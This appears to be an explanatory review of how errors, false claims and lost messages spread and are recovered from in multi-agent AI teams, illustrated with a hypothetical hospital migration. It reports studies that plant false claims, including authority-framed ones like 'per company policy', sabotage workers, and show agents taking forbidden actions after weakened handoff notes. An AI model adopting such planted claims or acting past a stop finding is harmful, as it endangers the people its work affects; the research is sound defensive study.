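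Letting workers warn one another directly may not save time if they also have an orchestrator. The hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and direct links, were the slowest, at 44.3 turns. Their rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent in centralized teams. The rate was only 3.2 percent in teams with direct links and no orchestrator, so the problem may be combining two systems of communication. A link reserved for emergencies could work better than one that agents use all the time, but the study did not include one.

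### How one false claim spreads

Xie and colleagues model a team in the way epidemiologists model an infection. In place of a disease, they follow one false claim, such as "the new database is empty until Sunday". An agent counts as having adopted the claim if it repeats it or relies on it. The model has four ingredients:

- **sᵢ(t)** is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t.
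- **aᵢⱼ** is 1 if agent i reads what agent j writes, and 0 if it does not.
- **β** is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in a given round after reading it from one agent that has already adopted it.
- **δ** is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether because it forgets it, corrects itself or checks outside evidence.

The rule for the next round follows in three steps. First, agent j passes the claim to agent i with probability βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t), so it fails to do so with probability 1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t). Second, if the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus that product. Third, new adoption can happen only if agent i has not adopted the claim already, while an agent that has adopted it keeps it with probability 1 − δ. Together these give:

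sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

Early on, when hardly any agent has adopted the claim, the rule becomes simpler. Nearly every agent can still adopt it, so 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1. Two agents rarely pass it to the same reader in the same round, so the bracket is close to the plain sum of βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t) over all j. If A is the table of all the aᵢⱼ, I is the identity matrix and s(t) is the list of all the probabilities, then:

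s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

How fast this grows depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the largest size of any of its eigenvalues. Roughly, it measures how strongly the team's links feed a claim back to agents that can pass it on again. In the long run each round multiplies adoption by about 1 − δ + βρ(A). The claim grows if that number is above 1, which is the same as:

**βρ(A) > δ**

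### Three workers or eight

For a hub-and-spoke team with two-way links, we can find ρ(A) from an eigenvector with entry h for the orchestrator and w for each of the n workers. The orchestrator reads all the workers, so the eigenvalue λ satisfies λh = nw. Each worker reads only the orchestrator, so λw = h. Together these give λ² = n, so ρ(A) = √n.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, so an agent is twice as likely to drop the claim in a round as to catch it from one colleague. With three workers, βρ(A) is 0.17, which is less than δ, so the claim dies out. With the hospital's eight workers, it is 0.28, which is more than δ, so the claim spreads. The tipping point is four workers. The agents are the same in both cases, but a larger team gives the orchestrator more sources to catch the claim from and more workers to pass it back to.

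Neither outcome is fast. With three workers, adoption takes about 25 rounds to fall by half, which is too slow to help on Friday night. With eight workers, adoption doubles in about nine rounds and then levels off because agents keep dropping the claim. At that point, the orchestrator would hold the claim about 37 percent of the time and each worker about 16 percent.

### How far claims spread in real teams

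To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and ran each team 20 times, for five rounds each time. The table adds ρ(A), calculated from each team's links.

| Topology | β | δ | ρ(A) | Agents reached after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way hub-and-spoke | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98.2% |
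| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 82.3% |

The one-way chain shows a limit of the growth condition. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and, by the condition, the claim should not grow, yet it reached 92 percent of the agents. The condition concerns whether a claim can keep reinforcing itself, but a claim can spread through a short chain by passing each agent only once.

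The fitted numbers have weaknesses too. Agents had no reason to reject a random codeword, which is neither true nor false, so a δ near zero is unsurprising. The experiment measured copying, which may be more common than believing. The researchers also fitted two parameters for each topology to only four points on a curve. They call the growth condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

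If β were as high as 0.67, correcting agents after they adopt a claim would not be enough. In the five-agent hub-and-spoke team, βρ(A) would be 1.34, but δ, the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, cannot exceed 1. The claim would spread faster than it disappeared even if every agent dropped it in every round. The team would have to lower β by checking claims before accepting them. In one hub-and-spoke system, a safeguard that tracks claims from message to message lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07.

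Xie and colleagues also tested a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, which they gave to the first agent in each of six popular frameworks. In five of them every agent relied on the notice, and in the sixth 89.2 percent did. Some of these teams included an agent assigned to review the work. The test is a reasonable approximation of the hospital's outdated plan, although the notice was wrong from the start and no one was using the data while the agents worked.

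In the two hub-and-spoke frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, the claim infected 100 percent of the team when it began with the orchestrator. When it began with a worker, it infected 15.9 percent of the team in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph.

A single β for every link cannot describe this difference. Suppose a worker adopts the orchestrator's claims with probability β_down, and the orchestrator adopts a worker's claims with probability β_up. Then βρ(A) becomes √(n × β_up × β_down). If eight workers accept everything from the orchestrator, and the orchestrator accepts a worker's claim one time in a hundred, the result is again 0.28. But a claim that starts with the orchestrator reaches all eight workers in the next round, while one that starts with a worker usually spreads to no other agent.

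A false claim also affects a team's work more often when it appeals to authority. In a separate test, a bare false statement seldom affected the team's final product. When the statement came with a phrase such as "per company policy", it affected the product in at least 85 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks. The hospital's plan has this kind of authority because it came from the administrator.

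### An orchestrator that checks and one that repeats

The orchestrators in the two studies had different opportunities to catch an error. In Kim and colleagues' study, they cross-checked the workers' reasoning before combining it, on tasks with definite right answers. Errors fell most on financial analysis, by 31.4 percent, which the researchers attribute to its structured numbers being easier to verify. Xie and colleagues used a codeword, so an orchestrator had nothing to verify and could only repeat the word or leave it out.

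Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, puts the value of checking into a formula. The paper applies ideas from gene regulation to the design of agent systems, and one of its theorems concerns n workers who each make an error with probability p. The whole job fails if any error survives. Without an orchestrator, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times the failure rate of one worker. If an orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, the probability falls to 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ, and the limit to n(1 − d) times. With eight workers who each err 10 percent of the time, the formula gives:

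| Share of errors the orchestrator catches | Chance that the job fails | Compared with one worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 5.7 times |
| Half | 34% | 3.4 times |
| 90 percent | 8% | 0.8 times |

An orchestrator that catches no errors leaves the team no better or worse off than having no orchestrator. Banu cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures as consistent with the theorem, but warns against putting them into the formula. They would not fit anyway, because both exceed the theorem's limit of 3 for three independent workers. The theorem also assumes that an orchestrator can miss errors but never introduce them, so it leaves out the main danger in the other study.

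No experiment here changed an orchestrator's access to evidence while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation of the disagreement is an inference. The two hub-and-spoke frameworks give it some support. When Xie and colleagues presented false statements as company policy, all of LangGraph's runs produced a corrupted result, but only 32 to 52 percent of CrewAI's did. They attribute the gap to how the frameworks coordinate and route work. CrewAI's manager is supposed to validate what workers send, while LangGraph's supervisor mainly decides which worker goes next. But CrewAI's manager gave no protection when the false claim was in its own instructions.

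### When there is nothing to check against

On Friday night, the hospital's orchestrator can check the pharmacy worker's report in two obvious ways. It can compare the report with those from the other seven workers, which have noticed nothing wrong, or with the plan, which describes the new database as empty. Both checks suggest that the pharmacy worker is mistaken, but it is the only worker that is right.

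Agreement among the other seven is weak evidence, because they all received the same false premise from the orchestrator. Banu's formula assumes workers make errors independently. When one wrong brief causes all the errors, comparing the workers' outputs will not reveal those errors, and the share the orchestrator catches could fall to zero no matter how careful it is.

The spread model applies to true claims as well as false ones, so an orchestrator that rarely believes mistaken workers may also be hard to warn. If it accepts a worker's claim one time in a hundred, a worker that repeats its warning for ten rounds has less than a 10 percent chance of being believed. A good orchestrator would accept true reports more often than false ones, but it needs some way of telling them apart.

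The orchestrator may still be able to find evidence of what happened. The plan did not cover live entries, but the database may record when each row was created and by whom. The orchestrator could look up the missing allergy, ask the pharmacy worker for the original row, or call the emergency department. An unforeseen event can therefore leave plenty of evidence for the orchestrator to find, if it has the tools and looks beyond its own plan. Some orchestrators, like the planner that Sourati and colleagues tested, have no such tools.

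Investigating a possible error also takes time, and contaminated work can build up meanwhile. Xie and colleagues found that teams had produced one round of contaminated work on average when they intervened at the second message, and 3.9 rounds by the sixth. This shows only that there is more to correct later, though they treat it as a sign that late corrections are harder. At the hospital, the orchestrator could limit the damage by pausing all eight workers before it investigates. A false alarm would then delay a migration that is not due until Sunday, while a missed warning could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that the patient is allergic to.

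Neither study tested whether an orchestrator would make that choice. Xie and colleagues planted only claims that the team should have rejected or ignored, so an orchestrator that disregarded every worker would have scored perfectly on the claims that started with workers. A better test would mix true warnings with false alarms, give only some orchestrators access to the live database, and count both the false alarms they believed and the true warnings they dismissed.

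## Lost messages and faulty workers

Messages between agents sometimes go missing or arrive damaged, which can keep a report from reaching the orchestrator. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately caused such faults in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Teams withstood these faults mainly when the same information could reach the final decision by a second route, and having a supervisor made almost no difference.

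### Three teams with one worker each

The study used 100 tasks: shopping, site administration and forum questions on simulated websites, repairs to real software projects, and office work. Three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) attempted them in three designs:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
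- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, receives its evidence, checks it and decides.
- **Flat:** the same chain as in the sequential design, plus a direct link that takes a copy of the worker's evidence straight to the final agent.

Zhou and colleagues could introduce faults at three points: the request that tells an agent what to do, the observation that a tool returns, and the handoff of finished evidence. The main experiment tested six faults. In one, a request was lost, and in the other five, the evidence at the final handoff was lost, late, out of date, incomplete or changed in meaning. The direct link in the flat team still carried the original evidence.

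With these faults, the flat team succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs, the sequential team in 3.3 percent and the hierarchical team in 3.2 percent.

Despite its name, the "flat" team is the sequential chain with one bypass link added, so comparing the two teams shows the effect of that link. When the final evidence went missing, the link raised success by 66.5 percentage points. It fixed 584 failed runs and caused no new failures. When the evidence arrived with a changed meaning, the gain was 42.3 points. When the fault affected a request or an observation, the gain was less than 0.7 points, because the worker had not yet produced its evidence and both routes depended on the same damaged information.

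The 53.0 percent therefore depends heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six were at the final handoff, the only place where the flat team has a spare route. In a second comparison, three of the five faults came earlier, and the link's average gain works out to about 22 points instead of 50. The low figures for the other two designs also come from teams that did not resend lost messages, though resending them restored every such run in a smaller test.

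Changing the model helped far less than changing the topology. In 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat design fixed between 19.3 and 27.0 percent of the failures, while switching models fixed between 0.2 and 4.5 percent. A better model cannot read evidence that never arrives. It might notice that evidence is missing and ask for it again, but none of the three models tested was a frontier model, so the study provides little evidence about how often the best models would do this.

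### Why an early loss did less harm

In the site-administration tasks, the same fault was repairable at one point and fatal at another. The table shows how often each team succeeded with the DeepSeek model when a single message went missing:

| Team | Missing request | Missing observation | Missing final evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
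| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The worker in these tasks loops through a site's pages, reading one table after another. If one table fails to arrive, the loop continues, and a later tool call may return another. The sequential and hierarchical teams had 110 runs with a missing observation. A later table arrived in 82 of them, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs received no later table, and all of them failed.

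The loop is over by the final handoff, and the design does not send any agent back to look again. In the 110 matched runs with missing final evidence, the worker had found the answer and sent it, but the evidence never reached the agent that had to decide. None of these runs contained another tool call.

Recovery depended on whether the agents' loop included a later step that could obtain the lost information again, rather than on the kind of fault. In the forum, software and office tasks, the agents took no such step, so no matched run recovered from a missing request or observation.

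If the hospital's pharmacy worker reports the vanished allergy while it is still copying, it can report the next one too, and the second message may get through if the first is lost. Subagents normally report only in a single final message, which gives the worker one chance to pass on the problem.

### Messages with a piece missing

Software can usually detect when a whole message fails to arrive, but a message with a piece missing may look normal. Zhou and colleagues examined 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records and found that 20.7 percent were silent failures, in which the run continued without warning and then failed. Silent failures made up 76.2 percent of the failures involving incomplete messages, 26.3 percent of those involving messages with a changed meaning, and none of those involving evidence that went missing altogether or missed its deadline.

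In one forum task, the worker's message reached the verifier without three required pieces of evidence. The verifier accepted it, and the run failed even though the answer was correct, because the scoring rules also required evidence. Some of these failures therefore reflect missing evidence rather than wrong answers. Requiring evidence may be harsh for a routine question, but it is about right for a warning, since an orchestrator that reads "possible problem in pharmacy" with no details has little reason to halt eight workers.

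A second route helped much less against silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 percent of the sequential team's runs and 16.6 percent of the flat team's. In the software tasks, every flat-team run with an incomplete message failed, even though a complete copy had gone over the direct link. The damaged copy probably looked complete, so the final agent had no reason to compare the two. The scoring rules may also have contributed.

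Suppose the pharmacy worker writes "4,200 records copied. One newer allergy entry was overwritten", and only the first sentence reaches the orchestrator. The full message may be in a log, but the orchestrator has no reason to open it.

### When the worker itself is wrong

Hierarchical teams did much better in an older study of a different fault. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sabotaged one worker in each team without telling the others. They either rewrote the worker's instructions so that it made mistakes that were hard to spot, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default in a fifth of the lines.

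They tested six frameworks on programming, trick mathematics questions, translation and judging the quality of texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and the average losses were:

| Structure | How the agents work | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its output to the next | 23.7 |
| Flat | Agents talk back and forth as equals | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent judges or coordinates the others | 5.5 |

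Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to its top agent receiving several versions of the answer from agents working on the same subtask. In one of the hierarchical systems, two debaters argue in front of a judge. If one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. In a programming team whose agents work in sequence, if the only coder is faulty, the tester has no other code to work from.

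The researchers also suggest that central decision-making itself helps, but their main experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A further test suggests that a linear team can become resilient without a supervisor. The researchers took a linear team whose programming score had fallen from 76.2 to 43.3 and told every agent to challenge the work it received. That instruction alone raised the score to 70.7. When they also added an inspector that corrected messages in transit, the score reached 75.0.

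The finding that the hierarchy lost little performance also applies only to faulty workers. In two frameworks, sabotaging the agent that gives instructions did more damage than sabotaging the one that carries them out. On 50 mathematics questions, a third team of agents scored 14 percent when its solver and critic were faulty, but 2 percent when its solver and planner were. With the other method of sabotage, the difference was a single question. These results agree, at least in direction, with the finding that false claims reached far more agents when they started with the orchestrator.

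### Hierarchies with one source and with several

The hierarchy that failed and the hierarchy that coped had different information at the top:

| Fault and team | What reaches the final agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged messages, hierarchical | One worker's evidence by one route | 3.2% success |
| Damaged messages, flat | One worker's evidence by two routes | 53.0% success |
| Faulty worker, linear | One worker's output, passed along | 23.7 points lost |
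| Faulty worker, hierarchical | Several agents' answers to the same question | 5.5 points lost |

In both studies, the team with a spare source or route did better. That team was flat in one study and hierarchical in the other, so redundancy explains both results and hierarchy does not.

A second route protects against lost messages but not against a faulty worker, which would send the same mistake down both routes. A second worker can expose that mistake unless both reports pass through the same broken channel. Neither helps when one fault affects everything. In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, the flat team succeeded in all 18 runs when corruption affected only the main route, and in none of 18 when it affected both routes.

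MetaGPT, whose agents all read from a shared pool of messages, seemed to handle lost information better than a faulty worker. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) removed essential information from what agents passed on, and MetaGPT still completed over 90 percent of the tasks it could do without the fault. Camel, a two-agent system with no such pool, managed about 67 percent. But when Huang and colleagues put errors into the work of MetaGPT's only coder, the system's programming score fell from 50.0 to 26.8. Agents could find a lost fact elsewhere in the pool, but they had no second version of the code. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models.

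The hospital's team has eight workers and an orchestrator, but each worker covers its own department, so only one checks the pharmacy records, and it reports by one route. For any given fact, the team is the kind of hierarchy that succeeded 3.2 percent of the time. Dividing the work made the team fast by removing the overlap that protected the judge and its two debaters.

Restoring all of that overlap would require two workers to copy each department. A ninth worker that samples rows from all eight departments and reports directly to the administrator would use less compute. It would have to read the live database, because the other workers' summaries would leave out whatever those workers had omitted.

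### A warning that passes through one summary

Neither study included a warning message. The messages that Zhou and colleagues damaged held information that the next agent was waiting for, so that agent had a reason to notice if it was missing, whereas no agent waits for a warning. Huang and colleagues used systems whose agents sent full messages, not summaries. In both studies the original task stayed valid throughout, so no agent had to abandon the plan or stop other agents mid-task.

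*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a warning. In its simulated office tasks, a reviewer correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval for sending a document. A second agent wrote a handoff note, and a third acted on the note without seeing the original rules. When the note stated the reviewer's finding directly, the third agent never took the forbidden action. When the finding went through a simulated series of summaries, it lost its force as a reason to stop in 97.2 percent of cases, and the third agent took the forbidden action in 31.9 percent.

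The warning often stayed in the note but was weakened. In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not delay the deadline. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in privacy tests. The 25-word summaries kept nearly all the practical facts but weakened or dropped many of the restrictions on using them.

With one set of damaged notes, the third agent took the forbidden action 81.2 percent of the time. Adding a plain label saying the action was blocked reduced this to zero. Adding only the unmet condition, such as the missing approval, left it at 73.4 percent. On Friday night, "stop writing to the new database" may therefore protect patients better than an accurate account of the overwritten row, if the message has room for only one.

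These tests were designed to make handoffs difficult. Some of the notes were written under pressure to deliver, and the third agent was told to treat the note as authoritative. The loss also varied widely between models. Averaged over all types of handoff, it ranged from 16.2 to 70.4 percent across the six main model configurations, and it was 2.9 percent for one version of GPT-5.4 in a smaller test.

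The reviewer in these tasks also understood the problem, but in a novel emergency, the first agent to see something odd may not understand it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small game worlds whose rules the agents had to work out. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models, including GPT-6 Astra, learned less in the second setup. For most of them, the last of the eight agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

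Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writers could also read the full record of earlier rounds, the two strongest models recovered 70 and 82 percent of the loss with notes of the same length, in the worlds where they had lost the most. Asking writers to record whatever they could not explain did not help. Liu argues that agents leave out observations because they do not yet know that they matter, so the next agent cannot combine those observations with its own.

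This could easily happen at the hospital. The pharmacy worker sees one row that is newer than it should be. The laboratory worker sees a patient number that did not exist an hour earlier. Each could pass for a data-entry error, and neither belongs in a report meant only to count copied records. Together they show that someone is already using the new database. The orchestrator could not connect them from the two summaries alone, but it would find both if it could search the workers' full logs for anything created since Friday evening.

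## Recovery from injected faults and sudden changes

Agents usually recover from a fault that comes with a clear signal, such as an error message or another agent that stops responding. They recover far less often when wrong information looks normal, as in the hospital's emergency, and retrying can then repeat the damage.

Most recovery experiments inject a fault into a task that remains valid. A few change the world the plan describes, which is closer to an emergency, but only in games.

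### Which faults a retry repairs

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, tested five faults on a chain of arithmetic steps, each of which uses the previous result. A single agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked through every stage, so this was a simulation of a team and not a real one. The researchers injected each fault through the agent's prompt in 30 runs, for 150 runs in all. They then presented the same sums as a loan application that passes from an intake officer to an approval manager, and did another 150 runs. The table shows how often the final answer was correct:

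| Fault | Arithmetic chain | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains wrong information | 0% | 0% |
| Subagents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the agent usually did the arithmetic itself. When the instruction was ambiguous, it guessed the intended operation about a third of the time. The last three faults are latent, meaning they look like normal content, and the agent never recovered from them. A stronger and a weaker Claude model showed nearly the same pattern on the arithmetic chain, except that the stronger one, Opus 4.8, recovered from conflicting results in 10 percent of runs.

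Automatic retries did not help with latent faults, because each retry started from the same wrong information. Suppose an agent must compute 4 × 3 = 12 and then 12 + 5 = 17, but its context gives the first result as 15. The second step returns 20, and retrying it takes more time and returns the same answer. To fix the error, the agent would have to redo the first step.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a similar divide in more varied work. They gave single agents 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros, with a library of 270 simulated tools. In each test they made a tool fail either visibly, with an error message, or silently, with an answer in the right format but with the wrong content. Some failures were temporary, so a retry would work. Others were permanent, so the agent had to find another route or, if there was none, stop. These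 are the average recovery rates of nine models:

| Failure | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Even with a clear error message, agents recovered less than half as often when they had to change their approach as when they only had to try again. The hospital's emergency most resembles the case at the bottom right of the table.

The models in this table had received a general warning that tools might fail, with advice on how to recover. When the fault was silent and temporary, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7 percent of tasks without the warning and 43 percent with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6 to 28 percent. The warning did not identify the faulty tool, so an orchestrator could include a similar one in every brief with almost no effort. At the hospital, the warning would have to cover more than tools, because the tools there are working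 correctly.

Larger models were only slightly better at recovering. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 percentage points more success on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery. Six models are too few to establish a trend, and stronger ones have since appeared.

### Repairing wrong information

Chen and colleagues also varied the length of their chain. A latent fault near the start corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage chain. They warn that this result is partly due to the design, because every stage uses the output of the one before it and a wrong number spreads unless the agent corrects it. The hospital's workers hardly use one another's results, so an error in one department's records might not spread to the others.

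In a more useful test, the agent received the correct result from the previous stage and permission to fix any error it found. It recovered from 67 percent of latent faults. With the same permission but without the correct result, it recovered from 8 percent, no better than the simplest systems in the study. The agent could replace a wrong number when given the right one, but it rarely detected the error by itself.

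Real teams sometimes have a reliable source to check against. Jia and colleagues injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems, running each on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. In one test, they replaced correct facts in MetaGPT's messages with plausible false ones. With GPT-5, MetaGPT still completed 45 percent of the tasks it could normally do, compared with 23 percent with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 did better because it compared the false information with the original task description, which was still in the agents' shared pool of messages. The zeros in *OrchestraBench* therefore probably reflect how little its agent had to check against more than a fixed limit of the models.

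A review loop also helped. When Jia and colleagues gave the systems plans with circular steps or nonexistent tools, MetaGPT, which works in a fixed sequence, completed 44 to 56 percent of its usual tasks. Table-Critic, in which a judge sends faulty work back for revision, completed more than 89 percent. But MetaGPT was writing code while Table-Critic was answering questions about tables, so the loop may not account for the whole difference.

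A task can still fail after the system fixes a fault. When agents chose the wrong tool or gave it faulty input, the systems' built-in checks fixed every fault they detected, but in the worst case only about 61 percent of those tasks succeeded. Earlier errors can leave effects behind, such as lost context. Similarly, restoring the missing allergy information at the hospital would not cancel a prescription a doctor had already written.

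A reviewer also has to be free to object. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust another agent unconditionally, then put errors into that agent's work. The system still completed 71 percent of its usual tasks with DeepSeek-V3, because the judge often ignored the instruction, but 6 percent with GPT-5, because the judge obeyed. This is one comparison between two older models, and the instruction was extreme. Still, a pharmacy worker whose brief describes the new database as empty is under a milder form of the same pressure, and a more obedient model may be more likely to dismiss evidence to the contrary.

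In some runs, an agent noticed that its instructions contradicted each other but had no way to ask the user about them, so better judgment would not have helped.

### Replacing a failed worker

Some systems recover by replacing a failing agent. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) attaches a monitor to every agent in a team. The monitor checks other agents' work against their role requirements and sends it back with comments if it falls short. If an agent fails too many checks or takes too long to answer, a separate "meta-agent" creates a replacement with a refined description of the role. The rest of the team keeps its existing plan.

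The researchers randomly shut down agents during the work, scrambled agents' prompts and corrupted the messages between them, first separately and then all together. Every system ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The last column shows AgentVerse, which did best among the rival systems when all three faults occurred:

| Task | MA-Mesh, no faults | MA-Mesh, agents shut down | MA-Mesh, all three faults | AgentVerse, all three faults |
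|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a graphical interface | 75% | 71% | 66% | 26% |
| Web applications | 60% | 54% | 50% | 18% |
| General-assistant tasks | 33% | 30% | 24% | 8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 68% | 62% | 61% | 23% |

The monitors detected every agent that had shut down, since a time limit is enough to detect a shutdown. They detected 81 to 94 percent of the agents with scrambled prompts, a fault that takes some judgment about the work to detect. On web applications with all three faults, the team's success rate fell from 50 percent with both the checks and the replacements to 18 percent without the checks, 4 percent without the replacements, and zero without either.

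Lee and colleagues assume that the monitors and the meta-agent never fail. They also tested only jobs that were still worth finishing, so starting a new worker always made sense. In an emergency, it could make things worse. Suppose the pharmacy worker stops copying because it has seen an allergy disappear. If it can't report why it stopped, its monitor may record only a timeout, and the meta-agent may start a new worker that keeps overwriting records. The system would need to distinguish a worker that refuses to continue from one that has crashed.

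### Actions with an unknown result

Engineers often try to make retries safe by making actions idempotent, so that carrying out a request twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested whether that is enough. For example, an agent might update a support ticket, but the program running the agent might crash before recording the update. After a restart, the program may make the change twice if it tries again, or be wrong if it assumes that the update went through.

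Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses through several versions of such a program, and kept a separate log of what had really changed.

- The simpler versions repeated an action in 117 of 200 tests with a crash or a duplicate request.
- One version gave each action a permanent identity, so that the target system could recognize duplicates. It never repeated an action, but after a crash that followed the change, it could not establish the outcome in any of 100 tests.
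- The full version also asked the target system what had happened. It repeated nothing and settled the outcome in all 100 tests.

The full version handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished without a saved record of it, so faults in its record-keeping left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The tests covered 24 invented cases and one program, so the results show how the mechanisms behave but not how often real systems would fail.

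Copying an old patient record is already idempotent, but a retry would erase the allergy again if a nurse had re-entered it in the meantime. Checking the database would not help either, because it would only confirm that the copy went through.

Another of Xu's results suggests a better safeguard. One type of action changed a case's status only if the case still had the starting status given in the request. Even the simplest versions never carried out this action twice, because the target system rejected the second attempt. The hospital's database could apply a similar rule and reject any copy that would replace a row that someone other than the workers had created or changed since the migration began. This would protect the allergy record even if no agent recognized the emergency. The designer would only have to foresee that someone else might write to the database, not that the old terminals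 would fail.

### When the plan goes out of date

Replacing a plan takes time, and the situation can change again before the coordinator finishes the new one. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in two video games. A language model writes a sequence of actions for every character it directs at once, and simpler programs carry them out. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup, and the researchers disrupted the game by making a cook drop an item, moving a cook or scattering some of the pot's contents. In Honor of Kings, a battle game, the model directs up to five heroes against a chosen enemy while the other characters act independently.

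Speed was a serious problem for earlier systems, which consult a language model repeatedly during play. Two of them scored between 15 and 23 in Honor of Kings on the researchers' measure of running time relative to real time, far too slow for a live game. SyncPlan scored 0.83 with a specially trained model.

It saves time by calling the coordinator only when the plan seems to need replacing. A small neural network receives the list of characters and objects that the remaining plan depends on, along with their current state and recent changes. From these it estimates the probability that the plan is no longer valid. The researchers compared this detector with having no detector and with replanning at two fixed intervals:

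| When the coordinator replans | Overcooked, disturbed | Overcooked, undisturbed | Honor of Kings |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the detector signals a problem | 94% | 96% | 86% |
| No detector | 82% | 96% | 71% |
| At fixed intervals | 24% | 18–29% | 73–77% |

In Overcooked, constant replanning was much worse than keeping an outdated plan, because new instructions kept interrupting half-finished work. The effect was smaller with a model that had no special training, but replanning at fixed intervals still came last. The detector's advantage in Overcooked is less certain, because the percentages and error margins match a sample of only 17 games per version. If so, 94 and 82 percent differ by two games. The 15-point gain in Honor of Kings is better evidence, although its error margins are also wide.

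An orchestrator should therefore replan only after the odd reports that matter, so it needs some way to recognize them. A detector like SyncPlan's monitors the conditions a plan relies on, so it might respond to a change whose cause nobody predicted. But it can use only the properties its designers chose to track. At the hospital, a detector would miss the nurses' entries if it tracked the number of copied records, but might catch them if it tracked who was writing to the database.

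Simple rules are even more limited. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues compared ways of deciding how to handle a task. A program that followed keywords and labels chose correctly in all 16 cases where the labels fitted the task, but in none of the 10 where they were missing or misleading. A language model that read the task description chose correctly in all 26. Labels are likely to be missing in a novel emergency, so a program that relies on them would probably choose wrongly.

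Robot teams face the same problem in physical space, where a late plan can be as bad as a wrong one. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, criticizes the evaluation of CoMuRoS, an earlier system that replans for mixed robot teams after a failure or a change in the user's wishes. The evaluation mainly scored whether each revised plan was correct, not whether the team could finish a long job despite repeated disturbances. Both matter in a disaster, since a correct evacuation route could be closed by a spreading fire before the robots reach the people who need it.

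### People and language models under repeated shocks

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) exposed human groups and groups of GPT-4 agents to the same changing conditions in a game where players collect apples from six shared trees. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain, and a tree dies when someone takes its last apple. The researchers added a greedy bot that harvested constantly. They also removed apples one to three times per game, each time taking between 30 and 70 percent on average from any tree that had more than one.

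Each group played nine increasingly harsh scenarios, with or without communication. Humans could send ten-second voice messages, and the GPT-4 agents could write up to 50 words at a time. The researchers scored how well each group maintained the apple supply, the number of trees, equal shares and regular access to food.

The human groups did well in all nine scenarios, and communication helped them only a little. Without communication, the GPT-4 groups did sharply worse as the shocks increased. Communication helped them considerably when the shocks were moderate, but they still did badly when the shocks were both frequent and severe. Because the GPT-4 groups also tended to use up all the apples in fewer than 250 steps, only humans took a longer test, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. They kept about 60 percent of the trees alive.

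The humans probably did better because they left the last apple on a tree, while the GPT-4 agents tended to take it. Both groups mostly shared information when they communicated, but the humans asked more questions and the GPT-4 agents more often announced what they were going to do. A question is more likely than an announcement to bring out an observation that a colleague had not thought worth reporting.

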